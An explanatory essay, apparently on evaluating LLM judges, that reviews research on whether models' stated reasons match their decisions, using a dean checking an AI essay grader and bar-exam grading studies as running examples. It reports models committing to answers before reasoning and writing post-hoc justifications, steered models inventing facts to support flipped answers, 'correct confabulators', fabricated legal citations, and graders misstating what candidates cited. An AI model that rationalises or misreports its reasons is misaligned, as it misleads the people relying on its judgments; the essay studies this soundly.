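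For an essay, the dean can also test the stated reason directly. If the comment says that the essay ignores the main objection, the dean can add a paragraph answering it and resubmit the essay. If the grade rises, the missing objection was probably an operative reason. If the grade stays at B-minus and the new comment criticises the conclusion instead, it probably was not. Barez and colleagues warn that deleting or altering steps in a chain of thought can leave the model with a text unlike anything it would have written itself. This test avoids that problem because the revised essay is still an ordinary essay. LLM judges often favour longer texts, however, so the dean should also submit a third version, with an equally long paragraph about something else in place of the answer.

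## Evidence from inside the model and from its reports of its own weighting

Even if the LLM judge raises the grade once the essay answers the objection, the dean still doesn't know when the judge settled on the B-minus. It may have worked out the grade while writing its comment, or it may have chosen the grade before the first word and written the comment to fit. If the comment lists four faults, the dean also can't tell from reading it which of them lowered the grade. Researchers who can look inside a model have tried to answer both questions.

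### Reading an answer before the reasoning starts

Each layer of a language model represents every word, or piece of a word, in a text as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether the model is about to answer yes or no.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built probes for five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a statement contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether someone's behaviour towards others is acceptable. The last is the closest to a fuzzy standard, although the researchers scored it, like the others, against an answer key.

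Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, before the model had written anything. They took 500 training questions, averaged the activations separately for the questions that the model went on to answer yes and no, and subtracted:

w = average activations before a yes − average activations before a no

They then took 500 new questions and measured how closely the activations for each one pointed in the direction w. The closer the match, the more confidently the probe predicted a "yes". The probe's AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" question above a randomly chosen "no" question, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The table shows averages over the five models.

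| Task | AUC of the probe | Change in accuracy when the model reasons first (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 |
| Sports | 0.910 | +9.4 |
| Logic | 0.748 | +9.7 |

On the questions about behaviour, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly before the models had written anything, and reasoning did not improve accuracy. The probe did much worse on the logic questions, presumably because the models were still working out the answer as they wrote. The sports questions fit this pattern less well, since reasoning helped nearly as much as it did on the logic questions, but the probe still scored 0.91.

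Cox and colleagues also replaced the models' reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed at most 20% of the answers. But when they replaced it with reasoning containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. So a model's early answer is often tentative, and the model will change it if the text it is given supports a different one.

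A probe can also predict a model's answer without having found a decision, because the activations carry the content of the question, which may itself make the answer predictable. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, checks for this by also predicting the decision from the text alone. The text alone gave a score of 0.631. Probes at three points up to three-quarters of the way through the reasoning scored only slightly higher, at 0.64 to 0.68, while a probe at the end scored 0.976. The decision therefore seems to have formed late. However, *Why2Speak* warns that a probe at the end may only be detecting what the model has just written, so the 0.976 is not evidence that the model gave its real reasons.

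How early a model commits to an answer seems to depend on how hard the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared the answers that probes could predict with those that a monitor reading the chain of thought could predict. For DeepSeek-R1, its measure of the gap was 0.417 on MMLU, a general exam, and 0.012 on a set of much harder science questions. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the moment of commitment by cutting off the reasoning after each step and asking for an answer, and found that a probe could detect that moment in several model families. Neither result settles what happens in grading. Choosing between a B and a B-minus is difficult in a different way from a physics problem, because no number of further steps will produce the right answer.

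### Pushing the answer the other way

A barometer predicts rain, but moving its needle does not change the weather. The direction w could be like the needle, a sign of the coming answer that has no influence on it. To find out, Cox and colleagues changed the activations while the model wrote:

new activations = old activations + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative α towards no. Because any large disturbance might disrupt a model's answers, they also tried pushes of the same size in random directions at right angles to w. These random pushes flipped up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if the model were guessing. Pushes along w flipped more, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models.

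One model correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible, but when the researchers pushed it towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and found the sentence plausible. In other cases the model stated true premises and then gave an answer that did not follow from them. A reader could catch either mistake. But an LLM judge pushed from a B-minus to a B could justify the higher grade by writing truthfully about the essay's merits, without inventing a fact or making a logical error.

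These experiments do not prove that the model acted on a decision it had already made. The researchers applied the push at every word, including the answer itself, so it may have partly tilted the choice of the final word. In the one reasoning model they tested, the probes had some success but the pushes had little. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with reasoning models that were deciding whether to call a tool (an outside program). Probes could predict some of these decisions before the model had written any reasoning. Pushes flipped between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the chain of thought often contained a justification for the flip rather than resistance to it.

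A model that commits early does not necessarily give bad reasons. At the colon, it has already processed the whole question, so it resembles a professor who has read to the end and knows the grade before she writes her comment, rather than the one who settled on a B-minus after one page. Her comment can still list the faults that led to the grade. Cox and colleagues think that w represents general concepts, such as "implausible", rather than a bare yes or no. If so, the activations may already contain something close to a reason. An early commitment shows that writing the reasons did not produce the decision, but not that the reasons are unsound or even unfaithful.

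The models in the main experiments were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the questions had accepted answers. The test requires reading and changing a model's activations, so nobody outside the company can run it on a commercial grader whose weights are unpublished.

### Removing the concepts behind an answer

Even if the dean knew when the judge had decided, he or she would still need to sort the four faults in the comment. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features. Only a few features are active at once, and ideally each corresponds to one concept, such as "cultural heritage".

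They had five models answer each question twice, once directly and once after a chain of thought, and listed the features that were active both times. These shared features are parts of the model's activations and need not correspond to any word in the reasoning. The researchers then removed them from the direct answer and measured how far its probability fell:

Δp = p(answer) − p(answer without the shared features)

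For example, if the probability fell from 0.9 to 0.3, Δp would be 0.6, and the model would have depended heavily on the concepts that its reasoning also used.

Removing the shared features generally had a large effect, while removing the same number of other features had almost none. But the degree of overlap between the two sets of activations barely predicted the size of the effect. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So even if a model's activations are much the same with and without the reasoning, that is hardly any evidence that the features they share produce the answer.

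For justifications, it matters more whether the text names the concepts that had the effect. Wang and colleagues looked at this only in case studies. In a logic question about the decline of Chinese folk art, the written reasoning mentioned some of the active concepts, but not every concept with a large effect. To test the professor's comment in this way, someone would have to find the feature for an unanswered objection, remove it and see whether the grade changed. The study also used only questions on which the direct answer and the reasoned answer agreed. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it leaves out the cases in which reasoning changed the model's answer, where the stated reasons are most likely to have affected the answer.

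### Asking a model for its weights

An essay grader has to weigh originality against evidence. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of weighing, which the experiments described so far did not. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. A character's options always differed in the same five attributes, and the researchers had given each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The training data included 50 choices by each character but not the weights.

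Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with other models and printed one of the choices, in which Prometheus needs a hotel. Hotel A is more central, larger, better rated, quieter and newer, so common sense favours it. But Prometheus may not share common tastes. To make miles comparable with decibels, the rule divides each difference by the attribute's range before applying the weight:

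A's lead = sum of [weight × (A's value − B's value) / range]

The hotels in this table are the published ones, but the ranges and weights are invented.

| Attribute | Hotel A | Hotel B | Range | Weight | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre (miles) | 2.8 | 4.9 | 10 | 60 | −12.6 |
| Room size (square feet) | 458 | 428 | 300 | −20 | −2.0 |
| Guest rating (stars) | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3 | 30 | +9.0 |
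| Noise (decibels) | 37 | 46 | 30 | 100 | −30.0 |
| Age (years) | 0 | 2 | 50 | −50 | +2.0 |

The contributions add up to −33.6, so Prometheus picks Hotel B, mainly because it is noisier. Nobody would guess that reason without knowing his weights, so random weights make a good test.

After the training, Plunkett and colleagues estimated from new choices which weights the models were using. These correlated with the secret weights at .84 and .87, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation, so the models had learned the characters' tastes fairly well. In separate sessions, the researchers showed the models more choices and asked them only to state how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the actual ones at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, without the training, the correlations were only .10 and −.01, so common sense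 does not explain the result.

A correlation of .54 is a real achievement, but the stated weights are still not very accurate. They account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights. As a rough guide, if the weights were normally distributed around zero, the model would get the sign wrong for about one in three. For example, it might say that Prometheus likes quiet hotels when its actual weight on quietness is negative.

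The researchers then trained the models on correct statements of the weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to .74 and .75, close to the best figure they cite for people, about .80. The training also raised the correlations for 100 new characters whose tastes nobody had taught the models, from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. This result is the most relevant to an LLM judge, which nobody taught how to weigh originality against evidence either. But the models chose between options with five measured attributes, while a grader has to judge how original an essay is before weighing its originality.

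### Accurate reports from the wrong source

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models found their weights by introspection. Learning to choose like Prometheus may have separately taught a model to describe Prometheus. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) raise the same possibility and set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input alone, and the model must represent those states as its own instead of just reacting to them. They re-examined an earlier experiment in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did about as well.

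The dean doesn't need introspection in this strong sense, because an accurate description of the judge's habits is informative however the judge learned it. But a stored description would cover only how the judge usually grades. If a student's name lowered one grade, the judge could report its usual weights accurately and still be wrong about that essay.

Atkinson and colleagues looked for an internal difference between reports that come from the decision process and reports that merely match it. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new weights accurately, and only late in training. Early in training in the main experiment, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the secret weights, while its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although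 nobody had trained it to report anything. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations between their reports and their choices, which the researchers cannot explain.

They then made 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well. In each pair, one model reported its own weighting accurately and the other did not. For each model, they estimated which parts of its newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting, and compared the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. This supports the idea that an accurate report and the decision share a cause. The test works without anyone reading the report.

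However, the two groups' scores overlap, so a low score does not prove that an individual model is unfaithful. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right account for reasons unconnected with its decision. Retraining such a model is risky because its choices could change while its account stayed the same. MYCIN did not have this problem because it generated its answers to WHY and HOW from the rules it ran.

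### Training for faithful reasons

One obvious way to get better reasons is to train on good examples, but in many examples the reasoning was written after the answer was known. Developers often have questions with good answers but no record of how anyone reached them, so they show a model the answer and have it write the reasoning. A second model then learns from that reasoning, much as new graders might learn from comments the professor wrote after choosing her grade.

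In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that telling the first model not to reveal the answer until the end made part of the problem worse. The reasoning shared fewer words with the answer but depended on it more, as measured by how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next word. Their explanation is that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. It worked better to have the model first outline the steps in abstract terms, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5", and then write the reasoning from the outline. Training that only removes the visible signs of rationalisation may therefore produce rationalisations that are harder to spot.

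Another approach trains models to describe themselves. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) adds a small trained component to a model that has already been adapted to a new task, so that the model describes how the adaptation changed its behaviour. A college that had used last year's grades to adapt a model to grade essays could use a similar method to ask the model whether it had learned to favour long ones.

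Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more general method. They argue that developers should stop scoring each answer separately and also train models to be consistent across related answers. In one version, training maximises

L + λ × average consistency

where L is the usual measure of good performance and λ sets how much consistency counts. To score a chain of thought, someone changes the factor that it called decisive and runs the model again. The score is 0 if the answer changes as the reasoning implied and −1 if it does not. Suppose an LLM judge writes that the essay would have earned a B if it had answered the main objection. If a version that answers the objection gets a B, the judge scores 0, and if it gets another B-minus, the judge scores −1. Nobody needs to know the correct grade, which makes the method attractive under a fuzzy standard.

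A judge that fails this check could improve by changing either its comment or its grading. Pres and colleagues call changing the grading self-alignment. It would put a language model under something like the pressure Peters described in people to act on the reasons they have given.

Consistency is also easy to achieve in useless ways. A judge that gave every essay a B-minus and the comment "competent but uneven" would never contradict itself. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they keep L in the formula. They also concede that strict consistency may make a model worse at tasks that require flexibility, and cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with the user. They argue for a research programme but do not report that it has worked.

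A better test of success than the number of influences a judge lists is whether its stated reasons predict its decisions on essays it has not seen in training. In the label-swap experiments, some models often mentioned an author's race when it had made little or no difference. Suppose the judge compares the two essays from earlier, one with 9 for originality and 5 for evidence, the other with 5 and 8. If it claims to weigh both equally, it should prefer the first, and if it claims to count evidence double, it should prefer the second. With several hundred pairs, the dean could count how often the stated weights predicted the judge's choice, and compare this with how often an outsider could predict it from common sense. The judge should also report the influence of a student's name if swapping names changes its grades, and its grading should not get worse as its comments get more accurate.

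None of the studies described here ran such a test on essays. A judge could also pass the test with a bad reason, and only someone who knows what makes an essay good could object to that reason. For example, if the judge wrote "Six pages is too short" and gave a higher grade to the same essay padded to eight pages, its comment would have correctly predicted its behaviour.

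## Expert grading of the reasons and repeated decisions on one case

Researchers have recently asked experts to grade the reasons computers give for their decisions. Most of this work is in law, where examiners are used to grading arguments and courts publish reasons that can be used for comparison.

### What legal experts object to

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates for membership take a multiple-choice test and then have two hours to write a judgment on a given set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three language models in the 2025 exam: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model. The official jury marked their judgments out of 100, with 90 points for substance and 10 for language, and the pass mark was 50. GPT-4.1 got 37, Claude 30 and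 Bielik 8.

All three got zero for their use of legal provisions. Between them, they cited articles that do not exist and applied real ones to the wrong point. GPT-4.1 also discussed a legal problem that was not in the case. It had answered 74% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with a search system, so it could find a fair amount of law that it could not apply. The jury admitted that the judgments had looked convincing at first.

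The standard is fuzzy because there are many acceptable ways to write a judgment, but some of these faults are not matters of taste. A reader who cannot say what mark a judgment deserves can still find out that one of its reasons is false, for example by checking the statute for an article the judgment cites.

Karp and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and asked it to mark the same three judgments. It gave them 88, 90 and 85, including 28 out of 30 each for legal provisions. Its marks for language were close to the jury's for GPT-4.1 and Claude, but it missed the errors that the jury thought should disqualify all three judgments.

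The jury knew that machines had written the texts, because legal rules prevented a blind test. Its members said this made no difference because the texts were so unlike a human candidate's. Their claim does not rule out bias, but bias cannot explain the citations of nonexistent articles. The models and the LLM judge are now old, and GPT-4o was not OpenAI's best model even at the time.

Graders gave a newer model higher ratings in a study of European Court of Human Rights cases. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent cases and asked whether the state had violated the right to freedom of expression. The Court decides such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with the right, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic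 society. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, compared the model's reasoning in 22 cases with the Court's and rated how thoroughly the model had dealt with each step, from 1 to 5.

The average rating was 3.95 when the prompt did not mention the four steps and 4.45 when it included an expert's description of them. Even without the description, GPT-5.4 nearly always went through all four. Raina and colleagues still call the reasoning "structurally complete but substantively shallow". Their examples support the word "shallow", though the ratings alone hardly do.

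One example is *Tergek v Türkiye*, which concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted the restriction, partly because prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for messages from outside. GPT-5.4 missed this point. On the second step, it wrote that the facts strongly supported a finding that the interference was unlawful, which would have settled the case, but it went on to the next step without making or rejecting that finding. It also relied on a lower court's ruling that the Turkish Constitutional Court had overturned. Its trouble with lawfulness is partly excusable, because the Court knew from the parties' submissions that nobody disputed the point, and the model did not have those submissions.

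The expert's description improved the reasons without improving the decisions. GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the Court's ruling in 77% of cases with the description and 82% without it, a difference of one case. Answering "violation" every time would also have scored 77%. Across all the rated answers, the correlation between thoroughness and a correct prediction was only 0.08. This casts some doubt on Moor's idea that justifications can serve as evidence where no decision record exists, because when there was a record to check, better justifications did not go with better decisions. The test is weak, though, because the model made only four or five wrong predictions with each prompt and most ratings were near the top of the scale.

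In both studies the experts read reasons that a model had written. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, instead showed an expert the passages that had influenced a model's prediction. Their model, LEGAL-BERT, reads the facts of a human rights case and predicts whether the Court found a violation. Two automatic methods picked out short passages as the model's reasons, and the researchers measured how faithful these were. Let p be the model's confidence in its prediction:

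Sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(whole text) − p(passages alone))

Comprehensiveness = max(0, p(whole text) − p(text without the passages))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is 90% confident when it reads the whole text, 85% when it reads only the passages, and 30% when it reads everything else. Sufficiency is then 0.95 and comprehensiveness 0.60, so the prediction depended heavily on those passages. (The researchers also adjust both scores for what the model predicts from a blank text.)

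The passages scored well for faithfulness but differed substantially from the reasons that legal experts would give. They seem to have been faithful but unsound, like the comment about six pages.

The human side of this comparison also has weaknesses. One expert chose passages from ten cases, and a second judged whether each set of passages, human or automatic, supported finding a violation and was enough to establish one. The first expert already knew that the Court had found a violation, so the human passages were also chosen to support a verdict already reached. The experts who wrote the guidelines needed four rounds and twelve trial cases, partly because they had to agree on when a passage "supports" a conclusion.

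Namazov and colleagues also found that an earlier dataset had labelled many cases "no violation" although the Court had never ruled on their merits. Only 652 of the 3,549 "no violation" labels in its training set were right, so it may take an expert to read even a record of decisions correctly.

### Six marks for one exam answer

The jury in the Polish exam gave each judgment a single mark, which hides any disagreements among its members. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council separately mark the same 15 answers. They then had 26 language models mark the answers, using the same question, official marking rules and model answer.

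One of the questions was about a company that dismissed its directors and registered the change two days later. Before the official gazette published the change, two of the former directors bought twenty refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. Part (a) asked whether the seller could make the company pay. The model answer was that the seller could, because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code prevents a company from relying on an unpublished change against an outsider who acted in good faith. In part (b), the new directors ordered refrigerators from another seller, and the company refused delivery because their appointment was still unpublished. That seller could claim damages, since the appointment was valid without publication.

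One candidate reached the right conclusion on both parts. On part (a), the candidate argued that outsiders could not be presumed to know about an unpublished change, and that buying electrical goods was within the company's purpose under Section 66. The answer did not mention Section 1023/1.

Under the marking rules, a correct conclusion gets 0 or 1 if the reasoning is "unusable", 2 to 5 if "somewhat acceptable", 5 or 6 if "acceptable", 7 or 8 if "good", and 9 or 10 if "very good". The rules do not define these terms. The table shows the marks from the examiners and the three models that the researchers studied most closely. The models named a category with each mark, but the researchers inferred the examiners' categories.

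| Grader | Mark out of 10 | Category of reasoning | Treatment of the missing section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | Unusable | Decisive |
| Examiner B | 7 | Good | Implicit, though not named |
| Examiner C | 8 | Good | Acceptable |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | Acceptable | Keeps the reasoning at "acceptable" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | Acceptable | Not named, but the good-faith reasoning is there |
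| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | Acceptable | Missing from otherwise sound reasoning |

All three models wrote short justifications noting that the answer did not name Section 1023/1. This is true and explains why the answer did not get full marks. But the examiners noticed the same omission and gave 1, 7 and 8, so the omission alone cannot show that 5.5 is a better mark than 1 or 8. A justification for 5.5 would have to explain how many marks to deduct when the candidate makes a similar argument without naming the section, and none of the three did.

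Noticing the omission is also weak evidence that the models understand the law. The answer key in their instructions relied on Section 1023/1, so a grader could find the omission by comparing the two texts. GPT-5.4 Pro had also taken the exam, and an examiner who did not know it was a machine gave it 2 out of 10 on a question about partnerships. Yet when GPT-5.4 Pro and the other two models graded that question with the answer key, they agreed with one another as closely as the examiners did. Grading with an answer key evidently takes less legal skill than writing the answer.

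All three models' justifications also wrongly credit the candidate with citing Section 1023, and two add Section 1022. In the published translation, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe as preserving the original citations, the candidate names only Section 66. Sections 1022 and 1023 both appear in the model answer, so the models may have taken them from there. Examiner A made the same mistake about Section 1023. Anyone could find it by reading the candidate's answer, without deciding what mark the answer deserved.

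Examiner A's comment also doesn't explain the total mark of 1. The missing section concerns only part (a), but the model answer gives five points to each part, and under the rules, graders must mark each issue separately. A strict view of the omission could justify a very low mark on part (a), but the candidate got part (b) right. So the examiner's mark may be harder to defend than Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest when they call both readings of the rules coherent.

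The marks alone show only that the graders disagreed. Read together, the six comments show that most of the disagreement was over whether leaving out the decisive section makes otherwise reasonable legal reasoning "unusable". The Bar Council could answer that question, which would give later graders a clearer standard.

### Why agreement among LLM judges is not validity

The three models agreed with one another much better than the examiners did. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

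α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Over the 15 answers, α was 0.77 for the three models and 0.36 for the three examiners, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Someone choosing between the panels might conclude that the models are better graders.

Nearly all of the difference comes from one examiner's marks on three answers, all of which omitted Section 1023/1. Examiner A gave them 1, 1 and 2, while B and C gave them between 6 and 8. Without these answers, the figures are 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. Without Examiner A, the figure for B and C is 0.76 across all 15 answers. The estimates are also imprecise because there are so few answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the panels runs from 0.03 to 0.76.

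More importantly, α does not measure whether the graders are right. Three graders who gave every essay one point for each page would agree perfectly. Agreement is good evidence that their marks are right when graders work independently and tend to make different kinds of mistakes, because they are then unlikely to all make the same one. Language models learn from much the same text, so their mistakes may well be similar.

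Raina and colleagues found a similar contrast when three models rated GPT-5.4's legal reasoning alongside the law students. On thoroughness, α was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. Each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the students' ratings are a poor standard for testing it. The students were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but their α is low because nearly all their ratings were 4 or 5. When almost every rating is high, chance produces much of the agreement and small differences of opinion make up most of the variation, so no judge's ratings could correlate strongly with the students' average. The models' advantage also disappeared when they rated conciseness, where their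 α was 0.08 and the students' was 0.11.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives clearer evidence from a much larger comparison. It tested three inexpensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and several "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The judges applied rubrics to 5,003 items from nine sets of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. Seven of the sets used mostly graded scales, and the table shows average agreement with the human ratings on those seven for the three LLM judges and a decision model called Jev. Agreement is measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and large misses count more than small ones. The last column compares each human rater with the average of the others.

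| Texts | Between judges | Judges and human labels | One human rater and the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Answers to ELI5 questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in chats about set topics | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
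| Replies in chats with set personas | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On every set, the judges agreed with one another better than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch mention two explanations that wouldn't count against the judges. The labels may be noisy, or the judges may all be stricter than the raters by the same amount. If people give three essays 3, 4 and 5 and two judges both give them 2, 3 and 4, the judges agree perfectly and never match a label, though they put the essays in the same order. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three LLM judges gave lower marks on average than the raters. The last column also suggests that the labels are noisy, because on five of the six sets that allow a comparison, the judges agreed with the labels about as well as one person agreed with the rest.

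The exception is the learners' essays, the set most like the professor's work. Human raters chose the same level as the other raters 51% of the time, while the three LLM judges matched the human label between 14% and 30% of the time. Decider, a decision model from Perplexity, matched it 47% or 51% of the time, depending on how the researchers put the question. A college that wanted grades like its teachers' might do better with Decider than with the LLM judges, but Decider cannot give reasons, so students would get a number without a comment.

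Neither innocent explanation fully accounts for how often the judges repeated one another's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how often the LLM judges repeated the wrong answers in which Jev was most confident. If the errors had been independent, about 50% of the LLM verdicts would have matched Jev's, but 96% did. For Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 48% and 86.5%. Some of these "errors" are surely cases where the human label is wrong, but a second LLM judge that confirms the first still adds little evidence. A dean who wants an independent check on a grade should ask a person, or at least an LLM judge that has been right where the first was wrong.

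Choosing a model for its agreement with human examiners can also exclude a minority view. Two of the three Thai examiners thought the missing section mattered little, so the average mark is closer to their view. A model that graded like Examiner A would agree less with the average, and a college that picked the model that agreed most would reject it. The examiners in the blinded evaluation of MYCIN also split evenly over penicillin, so no model could have agreed with both halves.

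### Treating like cases alike

Testing consistency doesn't require settling which examiner is right. On the commitment view, anyone who gives a reason in one case has to accept it in the next, unless the cases differ in a relevant way. An LLM judge that penalises one answer for a missing section ought to penalise another answer for the same omission.

The simplest test is to run the same case again. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had the three models mark the 15 answers three more times, with the setting that should remove randomness. Claude's runs agreed with one another almost perfectly (α = 0.998), while Gemini's α was 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro's was only 0.877. On one answer, GPT-5.4 Pro's marks had a standard deviation of 1.16 points, which is enough to move an answer from "acceptable" to "good". A candidate who received only one of the marks could not tell that they varied. Still, the models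 were mostly steady, so their marks were not random. Rerunning would not expose a fixed bias, however, because a judge that always prefers the essay with the newer date gives the same verdict each time.

Rewording is a harder test. If the dean rephrases the rubric or the essay without changing its meaning, the grade should stay the same. If a change removes something relevant, the grade should change. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues withheld the marking rules, GPT-5.4 Pro's average mark shifted by 0.87 points and agreement among the three models fell from 0.77 to 0.57. When they withheld the model answer instead, agreement fell to 0.47 and one mark moved by 3.5 points. These shifts are reassuring in one respect, since a judge whose marks stayed the same without the rules could hardly have been applying them.

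LLM judges sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so Rao and Callison-Burch shuffled the answer options. Shuffling stops this preference from building up over thousands of verdicts, but any single verdict may still depend on the order. When the dean compares one student's essay with another, it is better to run the comparison in both orders and treat the result as undecided if the verdicts conflict.

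These tests compare only the decisions. Comparing the reasons too can reveal inconsistencies even when the marks are stable. GPT-5.4 Pro noted that two of the Thai answers failed to cite Section 1023/1 explicitly. It called the reasoning in one "acceptable" and gave it 5.5, and called the reasoning in the other "good" and gave it 7. It credited the second answer with distinguishing registration from publication, but the first answer draws that distinction too. Some other difference may have warranted the extra 1.5 points, but there is none in the justifications.

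Three smaller models in the study gave marks that departed further from their own reasons. GPT-5.4 Mini regularly wrote that a candidate's reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then placed the answer in the category for good reasoning because the conclusion was correct. GPT-5.4 Nano took the strict view of the missing section on two of the three disputed answers, giving them 1 and 0.5, but gave the third 5.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote coherent legal analyses of all 15 answers but gave every one either 3.5 or 7.5, so any finer distinctions in its comments did not affect the marks.

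Examiner A treated the same omission severely all three times and so did better on this test than GPT-5.4 Pro, but the severe view could still be wrong.

The dean can also ask the judge to defend the opposite verdict. A fuzzy standard can often support more than one grade, so a model that writes a respectable case for both verdicts fails only if it changes the facts to do so. For example, the dean could ask in one session for the best case for giving the Thai answer a 1, and in another for the best case for a 7. If the model denies in the first defence that the candidate discussed what outsiders knew, but praises that discussion in the second, one of the defences is false. If it describes the answer the same way in both and changes only how much the missing section matters, it has found the real choice the grader faces. The dean should then check which side the model takes on similar answers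 when nobody assigns it one.

The published comments already contain a small conflict of this kind. Examiner A wrote that the candidate did not articulate the good-faith exception, while Gemini wrote that "the good-faith reasoning is present". The candidate argued that the seller deserved protection and could not be taken to know of the change, but did not use the words "good faith". Either comment is defensible, depending on how explicit an argument must be to count.

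### Ambiguity collapse

Ambiguity collapse occurs when a model settles on one reading of a vague term without indicating that others were possible. Gemini treated the candidate's argument as good-faith reasoning, and all three models treated the missing section as a moderate fault. Both are interpretations of the marking rules, but the justifications present the category as though it followed directly from the answer. A candidate who read one would learn that the reasoning was "acceptable", but not that one trained examiner had found it unusable and two others had found it good.

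Akarajaradwong and colleagues found much the same choice across most of their 26 models. On the three disputed answers, 22 models gave average marks ranging from 5.17 to 8.5, or from "acceptable" to nearly "very good", and none of the 22 treated the omission as fatal. These models came from many companies and included large and small ones. Three others averaged between 4.5 and 5, and only GPT-5.4 Nano, at 2.33, came near Examiner A's average of 1.33.

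Most of the models may be right that the omission was minor. Two of the three examiners agreed, and Examiner A's total of 1 is hard to reconcile with a correct part (b). The evidence comes from one question in one exam. But a college that consulted only the models would not discover that anyone could disagree, and asking more models would make the prevailing view look better established than it is.

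The examiners did not say that they were choosing a reading either, and their disagreement came to light only because three of them marked the same answer. Human marking can also treat equally good candidates differently. A candidate gets 1 if the answer goes to Examiner A and 8 if it goes to Examiner C. An LLM judge that applied one reading to everybody would avoid this. That advantage would be greater if the Bar Council had chosen the reading, because candidates could then learn the rule before the exam and argue against it.

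A justification that disclosed the choice would first describe the answer accurately, which here means saying that it cites only Section 66. It would then identify the word in the standard that needs interpreting, set out the readings that competent people might hold, and give the mark that would follow from each. Finally, it would say which reading the grader had adopted and why. For the Thai answer, it might run as follows:

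"Both conclusions are correct. On part (a), the candidate argues that the seller could not have known about the change of directors, but does not name Section 1023/1, which protects sellers acting in good faith. The rules do not specify whether reasoning that omits the decisive section is 'unusable' or only less good. I treated it as less good because the candidate gives the substance of the rule. On the stricter reading, part (a) would get almost no credit. The omission does not affect part (b)."

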